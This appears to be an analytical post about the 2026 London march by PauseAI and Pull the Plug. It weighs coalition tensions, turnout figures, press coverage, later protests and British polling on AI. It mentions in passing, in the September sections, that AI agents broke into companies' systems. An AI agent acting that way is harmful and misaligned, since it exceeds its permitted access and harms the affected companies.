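Pull the Plug and PauseAI organised the march together, but neither had adopted the other's priorities. Frieda Lurken of Pull the Plug told Transformer that both sides had good points, and that campaigners could talk both about what AI was already doing to people's lives and about "less likely but very serious" dangers in the future. PauseAI's leaders wouldn't call those dangers unlikely. In September 2026 Joseph Miller said that a 10% chance of extinction was "somewhat optimistic" if there was no pause (Foot, 2026, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*). Matilda da Rui told Heaven it was a mystery to her that anyone who understood the problem would focus on anything else.

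PauseAI also hopes that people who join because of present harms will come to worry about extinction. Da Rui described one way this could happen in Shaastra's *Pause before you leap* (2026). She fears that if AI takes over most people's work, they may also lose their political influence, even if the government pays everyone a basic income. Someone worried about jobs can follow this argument to a loss of control without imagining a rogue machine, though it would take further argument to get from there to extinction.

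There is little evidence on whether people move from one worry to the other. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's campaign within days in September, after warnings about extinction and news of AI agents hacking companies. Many of these recruits probably responded to the extinction warnings without first having a smaller worry. But hacked companies are a present harm, and it isn't known what the recruits had worried about before.

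Autonomous weapons may be a better link between the camps, since both can object to them. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, found that these weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, according to research seen by Transformer.

On 4 February, Miller (2026) wrote in *Joseph Miller's Quick takes* that most people in AI safety liked the idea of a broad protest but had misgivings about working with groups that don't emphasise extinction. He kept PauseAI's brand clearly separate from Pull the Plug's so that PauseAI's message wouldn't get lost. He also said that Pull the Plug's organisers were sincere and good to work with.

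Heaven found the march pleasant, even fun, with little sense that anyone's life was at stake, and suggested that the mix of causes might explain this. He met a man who worked in finance and had come with his roommate, partly because he had little else to do that Saturday. The man thought it would be hard for anyone to totally oppose the march. That helps turnout, but it also suggests he hadn't heard a very specific demand, since many people, including investors in AI companies, would oppose a worldwide pause.

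### How many people did each group bring?

Miller claimed that the two groups were equally represented, but another marcher guessed that Pull the Plug had three times as many people there. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, the marcher said the guess was based on sign-ups and matched what they saw.

The estimate that PauseAI brought about half the crowd assumes that its 227 sign-ups turned up at the same rate as in June 2025, which may have been unusually high because of the conference. The table shows how PauseAI's share of a 300-person march changes with the turnout rate.

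| Share of PauseAI's sign-ups who came | People | Share of the march |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 76 | 25% |
| One half | 114 | 38% |
| Two thirds | 151 | 50% |

The three-to-one guess is therefore possible if only a third of the people who signed up with PauseAI came. Pull the Plug would then have had to bring around 225 people, despite having fewer sign-ups than PauseAI. Some of them may have been regular protesters who came without signing up. The same marcher knew a long-standing Extinction Rebellion supporter who had noticed the "rent-a-mob crowd" that goes to every left-wing protest.

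Many people also came for both groups, and some for neither. Suppose that of 300 marchers, 90 came only for PauseAI, 90 only for Pull the Plug, 70 for both and 50 out of curiosity. Each group could fairly claim 160 supporters or only 90, depending on whether it counted the people who came for both. Miller's claim that the groups had roughly equal support is plausible, but it is based mostly on his own group's figures.

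### "Generic lefty anti-big-tech"

The first-time protester thought the march had turned into "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing", and said the main problem was that it was "generic". One speaker complained about monopolies and companies' duties to their shareholders, although neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a monopoly or was publicly listed at the time. Someone was also handing out leaflets against designer babies, though the protester didn't blame the organisers for that.

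The protester happily chanted "Pause AI" but kept quiet during "Pull the plug", which was also the name of a group they had come to dislike. They wanted people with deep disagreements to work together, but didn't feel the other side was cooperating. They guessed that Pull the Plug and the smaller groups had chosen most of the speakers, who affect the tone of a march much more than a few extra marchers do. Only two of the seven guests and organisers known to have given speeches were PauseAI leaders, which fits this guess.

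The protester might go to another PauseAI protest, but probably not one organised with a group they disliked. Coalitions can lose protesters this way, and the loss is hard to measure because most people who don't come back never explain why.

A full-time PauseAI volunteer replied that the protester's account seemed about right, but that the march was mainly for the public, journalists and politicians, not readers of LessWrong. The volunteer thought the coalition had brought in more people without diluting the message much. Another marcher trusted Miller's and da Rui's judgement more afterwards.

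Tens of thousands of opponents of abortion join the March for Life in Washington every year, so it is too simple to say, as some readers did, that a left-wing tone was inevitable because protest is a left-wing activity. PauseAI's protests had also gone off topic when Pull the Plug wasn't involved. A participant recalled that the most talented speaker at one protest, outside OpenAI in March 2024, was a woman who condemned AI companies for violence against Palestinians.

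Before the march, a reader had made a more fundamental objection in reply to Miller's post. The reader argued that a broad coalition is useful when a good policy is already politically possible and just needs more supporters, which isn't true of a pause. A pause could involve strict limits on who may own powerful chips and a deal with China, and the reader thought politicians would only consider these measures if they understood what superintelligence is and why nobody knows how to control it. Talking about other harms could distract them from this.

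The objection is a good reason not to rely on a coalition to win a treaty. It is weaker against this march, because PauseAI was only asking company heads for a public statement. Company heads already know what superintelligence is, and they might respond to pressure from people who don't.

### The argument over "techbros"

The chant about chief executives and "techbros" that infuriated the first-time protester was odd, because PauseAI was using the march to seek a favour from chief executives. It could also put off people who work in technology, some of whom PauseAI would like to recruit. *You should come to the AI protest*, written for the San Francisco march in July 2026, makes a special appeal to employees of AI companies, arguing that their presence would be a powerful signal because they can say they are building these systems and still want to slow down.

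Mocking "techbros" might help put people off working in AI, though. Fournes told Heaven that he didn't think pressure on companies would ever work, even though PauseAI's event page had predicted that "a bit more pressure" would win over their leaders. He preferred to protect whistleblowers and to convince the public that working in AI is a terrible job, so that companies would struggle to hire.

PauseAI UK's members were therefore arguing about strategy as well as manners when they debated the word "techbro" in their group chat. The member who thought the word's opponents had won didn't say whether PauseAI would ask its partners to drop it too. Like Pull the Plug, PauseAI has had rude slogans at its protests. A reader quoted in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI* had found a video of one where people chanted "open ai sucks".

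### Does talk of extinction flatter the technology?

The critical blogger had the opposite complaint. *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts* called warnings about superhuman AI "the worst possible popular front" because they had little to do with how people experience AI. The blogger sees "AI" as a marketing term for many different technologies, often put to bad uses, and thinks speakers who called it transformative were repeating the companies' advertising.

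Warnings that a product might overpower humanity can work as advertising, because they also tell investors that it is extremely powerful. But that doesn't make the warnings false, and it would be strange to promote a product by campaigning to stop companies from developing it. It has also become harder to dismiss the warnings as advertising since AI agents broke into real companies' systems.

Da Rui answered the charge of hype differently when Shaastra raised it. She said that catastrophic risks were already visible where people used AI in critical infrastructure such as defence, because a malfunction there could have severe consequences. This is a better reply to someone like the blogger, because even a system with limited abilities can malfunction.

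Many people in the AI ethics camp also fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, of the University of Zurich, tested this in experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025. People who read headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This suggests that the public can worry about both. But reading a headline differs from sharing a platform, where time spent on extinction leaves less time for jobs.

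The blogger and the first-time protester each thought the other camp had dominated the speeches. They can't both be right, and each may have noticed what annoyed them most. The blogger liked the crowd, which was mixed, but thought the speakers didn't represent it well.

### Numbers or a clear message?

Suppose two groups can each bring 150 people, and newspapers ignore any march of fewer than 250. The groups would get an article only if they marched together. But the article's space would be split between two demands, and a minister who read it couldn't tell whether all 300 people wanted a pause or only 150 did.

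Research on protest suggests that both size and unity matter. John McCarthy, Clark McPhail and Jackie Smith compared police records of demonstrations in Washington in 1982 and 1991 with news coverage, and found that a demonstration's size was one of the best predictors of whether it was covered. In an experiment published in 2017, Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave showed Belgian politicians different versions of a television report about a protest. The politicians were most impressed by the number of protesters and by whether the protesters agreed with each other. The experiment measured what politicians thought and said they would do, not what they did. Even so, it suggests that disagreement within a coalition can offset some of the benefit of its larger numbers.

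Groups can limit the damage by staying distinct. Will Hathaway and David Meyer studied American peace groups that lobbied together in the 1980s and found they cooperated best when they presented a common front but kept separate identities for their own supporters. Miller did something similar by keeping his branding separate.

Those peace groups also had a single demand, a nuclear freeze, which was much like a pause. The United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons, and each would check on the other. Even a single demand can become vague if its supporters want it for different reasons. Pacifists could support the freeze as a step towards disarmament, and cautious members of Congress as arms control. Up to a million people rallied in New York in June 1982. The following May the House of Representatives passed a weakened freeze resolution,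 then voted to fund the new MX missile later that month.

The London marchers sometimes used the same words for different things. In PauseAI's press release, Stuart Russell used "loss of control" in a warning about superintelligence. The Extinction Rebellion UK volunteer used the phrase for AI appearing in schools and workplaces before anyone had asked whether people wanted it. She also wrote that the marchers were asking for a pause, but she meant one long enough for people to decide together what to build. PauseAI wants a pause to last until scientists know how to make powerful AI safe, which could take much longer.

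### What did reporters think the march was about?

The first-time protester planned to judge the march partly by its coverage, and hoped journalists would say it was about extinction rather than bad billionaires. The table shows what the march was about according to six published accounts.

| Account | Main subject | A pause | Citizens' assemblies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infotechzy's copy of Heaven's report | Many different worries about AI, and a push for regulation | Only in slogans and PauseAI's name | Not mentioned |
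| Transformer | A new coalition between two camps | PauseAI's general aim | Pull the Plug's demand |
| Real Media | Regulating AI and big technology companies | Mentioned as something Hassabis supports | The coalition's demand |
| Evans | Fear of robots, lost jobs and extinction | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Extinction Rebellion UK | Public control over AI | Time for the public to decide | One way to decide |
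| MLex | Requests to the British government | A global pause on frontier research | Binding assemblies |

The last of these, *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, summarises a statement by the coalition, so it shows what the groups wanted to say more than what a reporter noticed.

None of the six accounts reported PauseAI's actual demand, which was for the heads of AI companies to support a pause in principle. PauseAI had put it in the opening sentence of its press release, and wrote that more than 300 people had marched to make it. This was an exaggeration, because Pull the Plug's sign-up form hadn't mentioned a pause. Four of the accounts mentioned citizens' assemblies. Evans didn't name either group.

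The coalition is probably only part of the reason news reports left out the conditional statement of support for a future treaty. Such a statement is harder to explain in a news report than a placard about extinction or slop, and reporters might have left it out even if PauseAI had marched alone.

The San Francisco march organised its coalition differently, around a single demand, which Sloan quoted in full in his report. *You should come to the AI protest* warned readers that they would meet people there who cared about water use or child safety, or who never used AI. A single demand in London would have meant asking either PauseAI or Pull the Plug to march behind the other's. For its own march on 5 December, Pull the Plug listed misinformation, surveillance, copyright and the environment among its concerns, but not extinction.

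## Which later protests were larger?

On 21 November 2026, PauseAI UK led a march from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street that probably broke February's turnout record. Estimates of the crowd range from "hundreds" to about 1,000. A march in San Francisco on 11 July may also have drawn more than 300 people, but its turnout is uncertain.

The other protests with a known turnout before November were smaller than London's.

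### San Francisco, March to July

On 3 March, three days after the London march, about three dozen people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco. They were angry that OpenAI had replaced Anthropic as the Pentagon's main AI supplier. Platformer described the protest as spur-of-the-moment and linked it to QuitGPT, a campaign urging people to give up ChatGPT. The protesters chanted against robot wars and surveillance, and chalked "Quit your job" on the street for OpenAI's staff.

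The mixed crowd included a climate worker worried about data centres, a retired teacher who hated billionaires, and David Krueger, a computer science professor who thinks AI could kill everyone. Krueger wanted a "broad anti-AI coalition", but the reporter left unsure whether one existed. Most of the people the reporter met used AI regularly, and several were loyal to Anthropic's Claude, so they objected more to one company than to the technology.

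On Saturday 21 March, a group called Stop the AI Race held a bigger march in the city. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, an essay by one of the speakers, is loosely worded but seems to mean that about 150 people marched and around 50 of them went on to a park. The marchers wanted the heads of AI companies to say that AI was moving too fast and that they would gladly stop if governments could get everyone to stop together. This is very close to the pause in principle that PauseAI had asked for in London.

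The American record claimed in the essay's title covers only protests about AI safety. According to a footnote, people with other motives had probably held larger protests against AI. The actors' picket in Burbank in 2024 was in fact about twice the size.

According to the essay, almost everyone there had a personal connection to someone else who was going, despite all the leaflets and posters. Most of them thought AI was quite likely to kill everyone, yet had stayed away from PauseAI's protests. The speaker compared recruiting marchers to getting people to see your band at the local bar, where only friends and friends of friends come at first.

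Stop the AI Race marched again on 11 July, this time asking every major laboratory to commit to pausing if the others did. The planned route ran from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A supporter predicted that hundreds of people would attend, but such predictions are weak evidence of actual turnout.

### What changed in September?

In September, tens of thousands of people joined PauseAI's campaign within days. Over the summer, AI agents had broken into companies' systems, and OpenAI later called its own incident a warning about the risks of increasingly capable agents, according to *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, a report by the Turkish state news agency Anadolu. Before the September surge, Jacob Coxon had also resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, and Evan Hubinger had backed him.

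Miller thought Coxon had made the difference. He told Foot that PauseAI UK had grown "pretty steadily" for three years, "and then suddenly last week it has all completely changed". The timing supports him, because the new supporters arrived within days of the resignation, well after the agents' break-ins became known. But the break-ins had probably made the warnings easier to believe, and news reports often mentioned both, so their effects are hard to separate.

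PauseAI had been giving much the same warning since 2023, but a researcher at a leading company was much harder to dismiss than campaigners as someone who didn't understand the technology. Some sceptics suspected a marketing ploy, which Miller called "totally understandable", adding that he wished it were a hoax. Marketing is a poor explanation for a resignation, though former employees may still own shares.

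PauseAI UK responded with an emergency protest at the gates of Downing Street. Laiba Rehman, whom Huck interviewed, helped organise it. She had put her astrophysics degree at Leicester on hold because she believed AI could wipe out humanity within two years.

Foot dates the protest to Tuesday 15 September, but IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) puts it on the Wednesday. Foot spoke to Miller there, so is more likely to be right, unless people protested on both days. The turnout remains unknown, since photographs of people at the gates and the number of new supporters can't replace a count.

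The protesters wanted the government to stop companies from developing the next generation of AI. Miller argued that this was easier than tackling climate change, because nobody would have to give up using energy. That is true for most people, who could keep their existing chatbots, but less so for investors and for governments that are counting on better AI for economic growth.

In San Francisco the September warnings had little visible effect on turnout that week. Torrez (2026) reported in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* that about two dozen people rallied outside Dreamforce, a large software conference, on Thursday 17 September, far fewer than in March. The next day a "small but vocal contingent" marched outside OpenAI and Anthropic to demand an emergency response to the AI race, Eastman (2026) wrote in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With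 T-Shirts, Marching Robots*. Eastman wrote for a conservative blog and plainly disliked the protesters, but Torrez, a local television reporter, had also found a small crowd the day before. Both protests were on working days, whereas the March one was on a Saturday.

### How many people marched on 21 November?

Ciudad CCS, a newspaper in Caracas, put the turnout at about 1,000. Two Anadolu reports, the earlier titled *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, put it at "hundreds". *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) also gives about 1,000, but it is a weak source and doesn't say where the number came from.

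These estimates don't necessarily conflict. A reporter who saw 900 people could reasonably write either "hundreds" or "about a thousand". Mills gives the higher figure in the same sentence as PauseAI's description of the march as its largest so far, so the figure may have come from the group. PauseAI had a reason to round up, although its figure for February, "more than 300", was close to other people's estimates.

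A turnout between 500 and 1,000 for the November march fits all the reports. The estimate of 1,000 would have to be more than three times too high for that march to have been no larger than February's. Mistakes that large happen, as the claim of "thousands" in February showed, but there is no particular reason to suspect one here.

This time, PauseAI UK marched to Downing Street to ask for an international treaty that would temporarily halt the training of the most advanced models. In February, it had walked past company offices to ask chief executives for a statement. Most of the marchers at Downing Street were young, according to Ciudad CCS. One of their placards said it was still not too late to regulate, a line also used at the February march.

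One marcher wanted a worldwide ban on superintelligence and compared it to the ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. That comparison is encouraging because every country eventually joined the CFC treaty. Chemical companies, however, could sell substitutes for CFCs. An AI company that stopped frontier development could still sell its existing models, but it would have no obvious substitute for the much more powerful ones it had hoped to build.

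The marchers Anadolu interviewed described much more similar worries than people had in February. A 24-year-old feared extinction, a 60-year-old feared a loss of control that could end in extinction, and a 33-year-old feared that a superintelligence without human values might kill everyone in pursuit of more power. The 33-year-old, who gave his name as Chris, thought cyber security risks were also massive, but treated them as a separate problem. He wanted an immediate moratorium on training the largest systems until people could do it safely.

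Journalists also reported what PauseAI was asking for, which the main accounts of the February march had left out. Marching without Pull the Plug, the simpler demand, and the September warnings, which had made extinction a familiar subject in the news, may all have helped.

If about 1,000 people attended, this was the largest known protest specifically about AI, unless the animation workers' rally of 2024 counts. The February march and the actors' picket were both much smaller. The combined turnout of the marches in several cities on 14 November is unknown.

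### March Against the Machines

Two weeks later, on Saturday 5 December, Pull the Plug led its own march from the same starting point. The Italian news agency LaPresse put the turnout in the hundreds in *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026). The marchers carried giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and they too went to Downing Street, according to Mills.

Pull the Plug had a much larger coalition than in February. More than 30 organisations supported the march, including Amnesty International UK, Black Lives Matter UK, Campaign Against Climate Change and Extinction Rebellion. Green Christian's *March Against The Machines* (2026) invited supporters to help carry the group's banner. It argued that people of faith could help find uses of AI that are just, and added "psycho-spiritual" effects to the usual concerns about AI.

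The demands had also become broader. In February, Pull the Plug asked for citizens' assemblies with binding powers. For the December protest, it called on the government to regulate AI and listen to the people, which a climate group, a human rights charity and a church group could all support without agreeing on how to do it.

The organisers tried to raise turnout by offering pay-what-you-can places on buses and holding a placard-making evening three days before the march. The Pull the Plug sign-up form also let people join a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. Even so, a turnout in the hundreds is modest for so many groups. If 30 organisations had each brought 20 people, they would have made a crowd of 600 before anyone else arrived. An organisation can easily lend its name to a march without many of its members coming.

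It is impossible to say whether this march was larger than February's, because "hundreds" could describe either. It was probably smaller than PauseAI UK's. The organisers called it one of the largest demonstrations against AI ever held, and they would probably have called it the largest if they had thought more than 1,000 people were there.

The table lists the protests after February for which at least the date, place and main demand are clear.

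| Date in 2026 | Place | Organiser | Main demand | Turnout | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | OpenAI, San Francisco | QuitGPT campaigners | No AI for mass surveillance or killer robots | About three dozen | Platformer |
| 21 March | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Company heads to say they want to stop together | About 150 | A speaker's essay |
| 11 July | AI company offices, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | A commitment to pause if others do | Unknown | None |
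| 15 or 16 September | Downing Street, London | PauseAI UK | A halt to the next generation of AI | Unknown | None |
| 17 September | Dreamforce, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | An end to the race | About two dozen | Torrez |
| 18 September | OpenAI and Anthropic, San Francisco | Unclear | An emergency response to the race | "Small" | Eastman |
| 21 November | BBC to Downing Street, London | PauseAI UK | A treaty to pause frontier development | Hundreds to about 1,000 | Anadolu; Ciudad CCS |
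| 5 December | From the BBC, London | Pull the Plug, with over 30 groups | Regulation and democratic oversight | Hundreds | LaPresse |

### Did the growth follow Miller's trend?

Miller had claimed that attendance at PauseAI UK's protests doubled about every seven months. At that rate, attendance would have grown from 300 in February to about 710 at the November march, which took place 266 days (about 8.7 months) later.

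If 1,000 people came to November's march, the crowd was 3.3 times the size of February's after 8.7 months, which means it doubled about every five months. That rate depends heavily on the starting figure. PauseAI UK led November's march alone, so it may be fairer to start from its likely share of February's crowd, about 150 people.

| Starting figure in February | 500 came in November | 700 came | 1,000 came |
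|---|---|---|---|
| 300, the whole march | Doubling every 11.9 months | 7.1 months | 5.0 months |
| 150, PauseAI's likely share | 5.0 months | 3.9 months | 3.2 months |

All six doubling times are compatible with what reporters wrote. Miller's seven months falls inside the range, but so would many other guesses.

Even with perfect counts, two marches could not show that growth was exponential, because a straight line also fits any two points. Linear growth from 300 to 1,000 means adding 80 people a month, which would give a crowd of about 1,720 by late August 2027. Doubling every five months would give nearly 3,500. The crowd could also have jumped once, in September, and could stay at around 1,000. Only later marches could show which is right.

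How attendance grows depends on how people hear about a protest. If marchers mostly bring their friends, as in San Francisco in March, a crowd twice as large brings twice as many newcomers, and attendance grows exponentially until the marchers run out of friends who might come. If people join because of a news story, their number doesn't depend on the size of the last march. They arrive all at once and may not come back once the coverage ends.

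Miller's description of September as the week when everything changed fits a sudden jump better than steady growth. But the jump in turnout may have been fairly small. If the seven-month trend had continued, it would have accounted for about 710 of the 1,000 marchers, and the September surge for fewer than 300.

That is a small number compared with tens of thousands of sign-ups. Even if only 20,000 people had joined and every marcher was one of them, just 5% of the new supporters would have marched. Many may live far from London, and signing up takes a minute, while marching takes most of a Saturday. PauseAI therefore has many supporters who might march next time, but no good evidence yet of how many will.

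### Did the February partners stay together?

After their joint march, PauseAI UK and Pull the Plug marched separately in the autumn. They set off from the same place on Saturdays two weeks apart, and it isn't clear whether either group supported the other's march.

The reports of the November march name only PauseAI UK as its organiser and don't mention Pull the Plug or Extinction Rebellion. LaPresse lists five of the more than 30 organisations that supported the December protest. PauseAI isn't one of the five, but it could be among those the agency left out. Pull the Plug had invited "any and all organisations and individuals" concerned about AI, which includes PauseAI, but its sign-up form had no bloc for people worried about AI safety, who would have had to tick "Other".

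The groups' changed circumstances can explain the separation without a quarrel. In February neither group had shown that it could bring several hundred people to a march by itself. By November PauseAI UK could, and it no longer had to share speaking time with people who wanted to talk about monopolies. Pull the Plug had meanwhile found dozens of partners whose concerns were closer to its own.

Their messages still overlapped at times. In September a Pull the Plug activist halted a panel called "Why London, Why Now?" at an AI event run by a design app company. She shouted that people were frightened to hear of a 10% chance that AI would destroy everyone within ten years, according to Anadolu's *Londra'daki yapay zeka etkinliğinde "yapay zeka insanlardan çalıyor" eylemi*. She was just as worried that 500 data centres would push two-thirds of the country into drought, a claim that is hard to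 believe given how little of England's water they use. The extinction figure came from the warnings that had brought PauseAI its new supporters, yet Pull the Plug left extinction out of the publicity for its December march. One of the groups that joined the march was called Women in Safe AI, so some of the crowd may have come from the AI safety camp.

The same person could go to both marches, so holding them separately didn't necessarily divide the movement's supporters, and adding the two crowds together would overstate the number of people willing to protest about AI in London. But it did mean the government heard two different requests within a fortnight, one for an international treaty and one for regulation with more public control.

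## Did the march influence opinion, companies or government?

There is no good evidence that the march changed public opinion, any company's plans or government policy. But a march of 300 people could easily have had effects too small to measure, and nobody set up a study to look for them.

### What did the public think before the march?

Most British people already wanted tighter control of AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute polled 1,928 adults in late 2025, and *Great (public) expectations*, by its associate director (Parker, 2025), gives some of the results. Of those polled, 89% agreed that companies should have to prove AI products safe before releasing them, even if that delayed the release. Almost three-quarters favoured restricting or banning some uses on ethical or social grounds, even if those uses helped the economy, and 84% worried that the government would put the technology industry's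 needs ahead of the public's.

Questions like these can make support look stronger than it is. People tend to agree with any reasonable-sounding statement in a poll, and this one didn't name any product they would have to wait for. Only 38% thought it was important to keep up with other countries on AI even if this meant lighter rules. That result is more telling because people were again asked to agree with a statement, and most didn't.

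Support for regulation had been growing for some time. In an earlier survey of 3,513 people, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025). Support for regulation can't be confined to the left, since 89% of adults share it, although the speeches in King's Cross may have sounded left-wing. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) did find that people's politics shape how they see AI.

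How many people say they share PauseAI's fear of extinction depends heavily on whether the pollster mentions AI. In a December 2025 YouGov survey, 75% of Britons were concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity. Another survey asked British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, without giving them a list. Only about 9% mentioned AI. Climate change came up in 58% of answers and nuclear weapons in 42%.

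Polls also showed support for something close to PauseAI's policy. *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI* (Perrigo, 2025) reported a YouGov poll of 2,344 adults in which 60% favoured banning the development of "smarter-than-human" AI. Only 9% trusted the heads of technology companies to act in the public interest on regulation, which is a problem for a campaign that wants promises from them. In a later YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI, 73% supported halting the "quick development of superintelligence" (*2025 Poll Results*, 2025), though that could include people who would be happy with slow development.

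None of these polls asked about binding citizens' assemblies, so it is hard to say how popular Pull the Plug's main demand was.

### Where did the public and the marchers differ?

Seven weeks after the march, the polling company Opinium questioned 2,000 adults for King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). Many expressed views similar to the marchers'. Nearly half (48%) would rather avoid AI-based technologies, 41% were afraid of AI, and only 24% thought it was positive for humanity. Job losses worried them most, with 69% concerned about the economic impact and 57% expecting AI to eliminate far more jobs than it creates. In the same poll, 66% wanted AI companies closely regulated even if this slowed innovation, according to King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds*.

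But 43% expected to use AI in future, and only 26% didn't. A much larger survey by the government's science and technology department (DSIT, 2026) found that 59% of adults had used generative AI in the previous three months. In October YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reported that half the country still used it every week. A boycott would therefore mean many people giving up something they use, whereas PauseAI's demand would let them keep their chatbots.

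The public also ranked the dangers of AI differently from the marchers. In June 2026 Britain's statistics office, ONS (2026), asked 3,510 adults how AI could harm their lives. The most common answers were difficulty telling whether news or information is fake (81%) and the use of personal data without consent (77%). Lydia's chants covered data, but the speakers in King's Cross said very little about fake news or information.

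Asked which tasks they would trust AI to do, 24% of adults chose creative ones, which was among the highest figures for any task and would have disappointed the illustrators on the march. A third wouldn't trust AI with anything. The 24% figure suggests that many people don't think only humans should do creative work, though they may still disapprove of how developers trained the AI.

Mad Youth Organise might have been more encouraged by YouGov's *How do Britons think AI will impact the UK*, from May 2026, in which 47% of respondents supported a tax on work done by AI and 20% opposed it. Labour, Liberal Democrat and Green voters were the most supportive, while Reform UK voters were split almost evenly. This tax differs from the campaign's "misery tax" on large technology companies, but both would make businesses that profit from technology pay for some of its effects.

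In the ONS survey, the problems people most often named as facing the country were the cost of living (88%), the NHS (78%) and the economy (70%), not AI. A government can safely ignore a view that most voters hold if few of them vote on it. A march can show that people feel strongly, because marching takes more effort than answering a pollster, but a march of 300 also suggests that few people were willing to make that effort.

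### Did opinion move after February?

Opinion of AI became more negative, but the surveys can't show whether the march caused the change. The ONS has asked the same two questions several times, with slightly different definitions of AI.

| Answer in the ONS survey | November 2023 | August 2024 | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree that AI will benefit me | 14% | – | 20% | 27% |
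| AI has more risks than benefits | 26% | 25% | Not asked | 38% |
| Don't know whether it has more risks or benefits | 12% | 10% | Not asked | 5% |

The share of people who didn't expect to benefit rose by six points in the 21 months to August 2025, then by seven points in the next ten months. Opinion was worsening faster, but six of those ten months came before the march. The other question is even less useful for dating any change, because 18 of the 22 months between its last two readings came before the march.

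The share of people who expected to benefit from AI hardly changed, at 38% in 2023 and 36% in 2026, while the share with no view either way fell from 47% to 37%. Undecided people seem to have been turning into critics. Campaigning could explain this change, but so could worry about work. The share of adults who named employment as an important issue rose by 13 points in a year, and the Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* (2026) suggested that AI was adding to fears about the job market.

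Even a perfectly timed survey would probably have missed any effect of the march. With samples of about 3,500 people, chance alone can shift results like these by around two percentage points between surveys. Two per cent of British adults is about 1.1 million people, so each of the 300 marchers would have had to change more than 3,500 people's minds for the ONS to detect an effect.

DSIT's survey comes closest to a natural experiment. Its last batch of questionnaires went out at the beginning of February, and people could reply until the end of March, so some answered before the march and others after it. Comparing the two groups would at least rule out a large effect, but DSIT has published only the combined results, and the comparison would still be limited by sample size.

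Later surveys show the same trend. By the summer, more than two in five people were deliberately limiting their use of AI, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*. Kate Devlin, one of its authors, said anti-AI sentiment seemed to be rising. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published in September, linked its polling to that week's warnings about AI, not to any protest.

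### How much press did the march get?

PauseAI UK lists MIT Technology Review, The Independent and The Wall Street Journal among the outlets that covered the march. That is impressive for 300 people, since much larger London marches often get no coverage in foreign newspapers. The novelty probably helped, as an editor might send a reporter to a march against AI but not to another climate march.

The most detailed reports appeared in MIT Technology Review and Transformer, which both write for people interested in technology, many of whom would already have known the arguments. The Independent and The Wall Street Journal reach more people unfamiliar with those arguments.

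Evans told readers of The Spectator about the march in an article that joked about it. The article came out seven weeks after the march and named neither of the groups that organised it, so interested readers would have had trouble finding them. Evans fairly pointed out that a speaker outside Meta called for "binding new regulations" without explaining how anyone would enforce them.

The march also had to compete for news coverage with the American attack on Iran. Real Media, writing the following week, described American forces bombing schools and torpedoing boats over the previous few days. Nobody has measured whether the war pushed the march out of the news, but it probably did, because newspapers and news programmes have limited space. Competition for coverage can affect what governments do. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg studied about 5,000 natural disasters and found in 2007 that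 the American government was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games.

### Did any company respond?

OpenAI declined to comment on the march. There is no sign that it, Meta or Google changed anything because of it.

PauseAI had asked for statements from two more company heads, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. By September, more than six months after the march, both had publicly supported slowing down. But by then AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, and some of the industry's own researchers were warning of extinction. Either of those is a more convincing reason for their support than a protest on a Saturday, when hardly anyone was in the offices. Demis Hassabis's remark can't have resulted from the march, because he made it in January.

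Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, didn't expect pressure on companies to work. He hoped instead to make it harder for them to recruit.

This plan has some advantages over asking for statements. Frontier AI depends on a fairly small number of highly skilled people, so deterring a few dozen of them could matter more than mildly worrying a million members of the public. According to Real Media, two safety researchers, one at OpenAI and one at Anthropic, quit in February and made their concerns public. They did so before the march, so it can't have persuaded them.

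Students would be difficult to convince. King's College London also polled 1,000 of them in April and found that 47% thought AI was positive for the UK, compared with 28% of the general public. Among male students, 58% thought so, and 60% expected AI to improve their work. But students were more likely than other people to think AI would destroy jobs fast enough to cause civil unrest (34%, against 22%).

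The plan could also backfire, because it would most easily put off people who worry about the risks, and if they stay away, companies will hire people who worry less. Campaigners who favour it can reply that safety staff have limited power over a company's decisions anyway, and that they make the company look more responsible than it is. Which side is right depends on how much influence those employees have, and outsiders can't easily tell.

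### What did the government do after the march?

There is no record of a minister or MP citing the march as a reason for any action. Ministers also did not promise a binding citizens' assembly or an international pause.

The government had already decided on its approach to AI. In December 2025 Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that she would not bring in a "big all-encompassing bill" on AI, Parker reported. She preferred to look for particular areas that needed new rules. Policy in the spring of 2026 followed that pattern, and the main steps on copyright, chatbots and facial recognition were all under way before the march.

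A new prime minister took office in July, so any later change of policy could reflect the new leader's own views rather than the march's influence.

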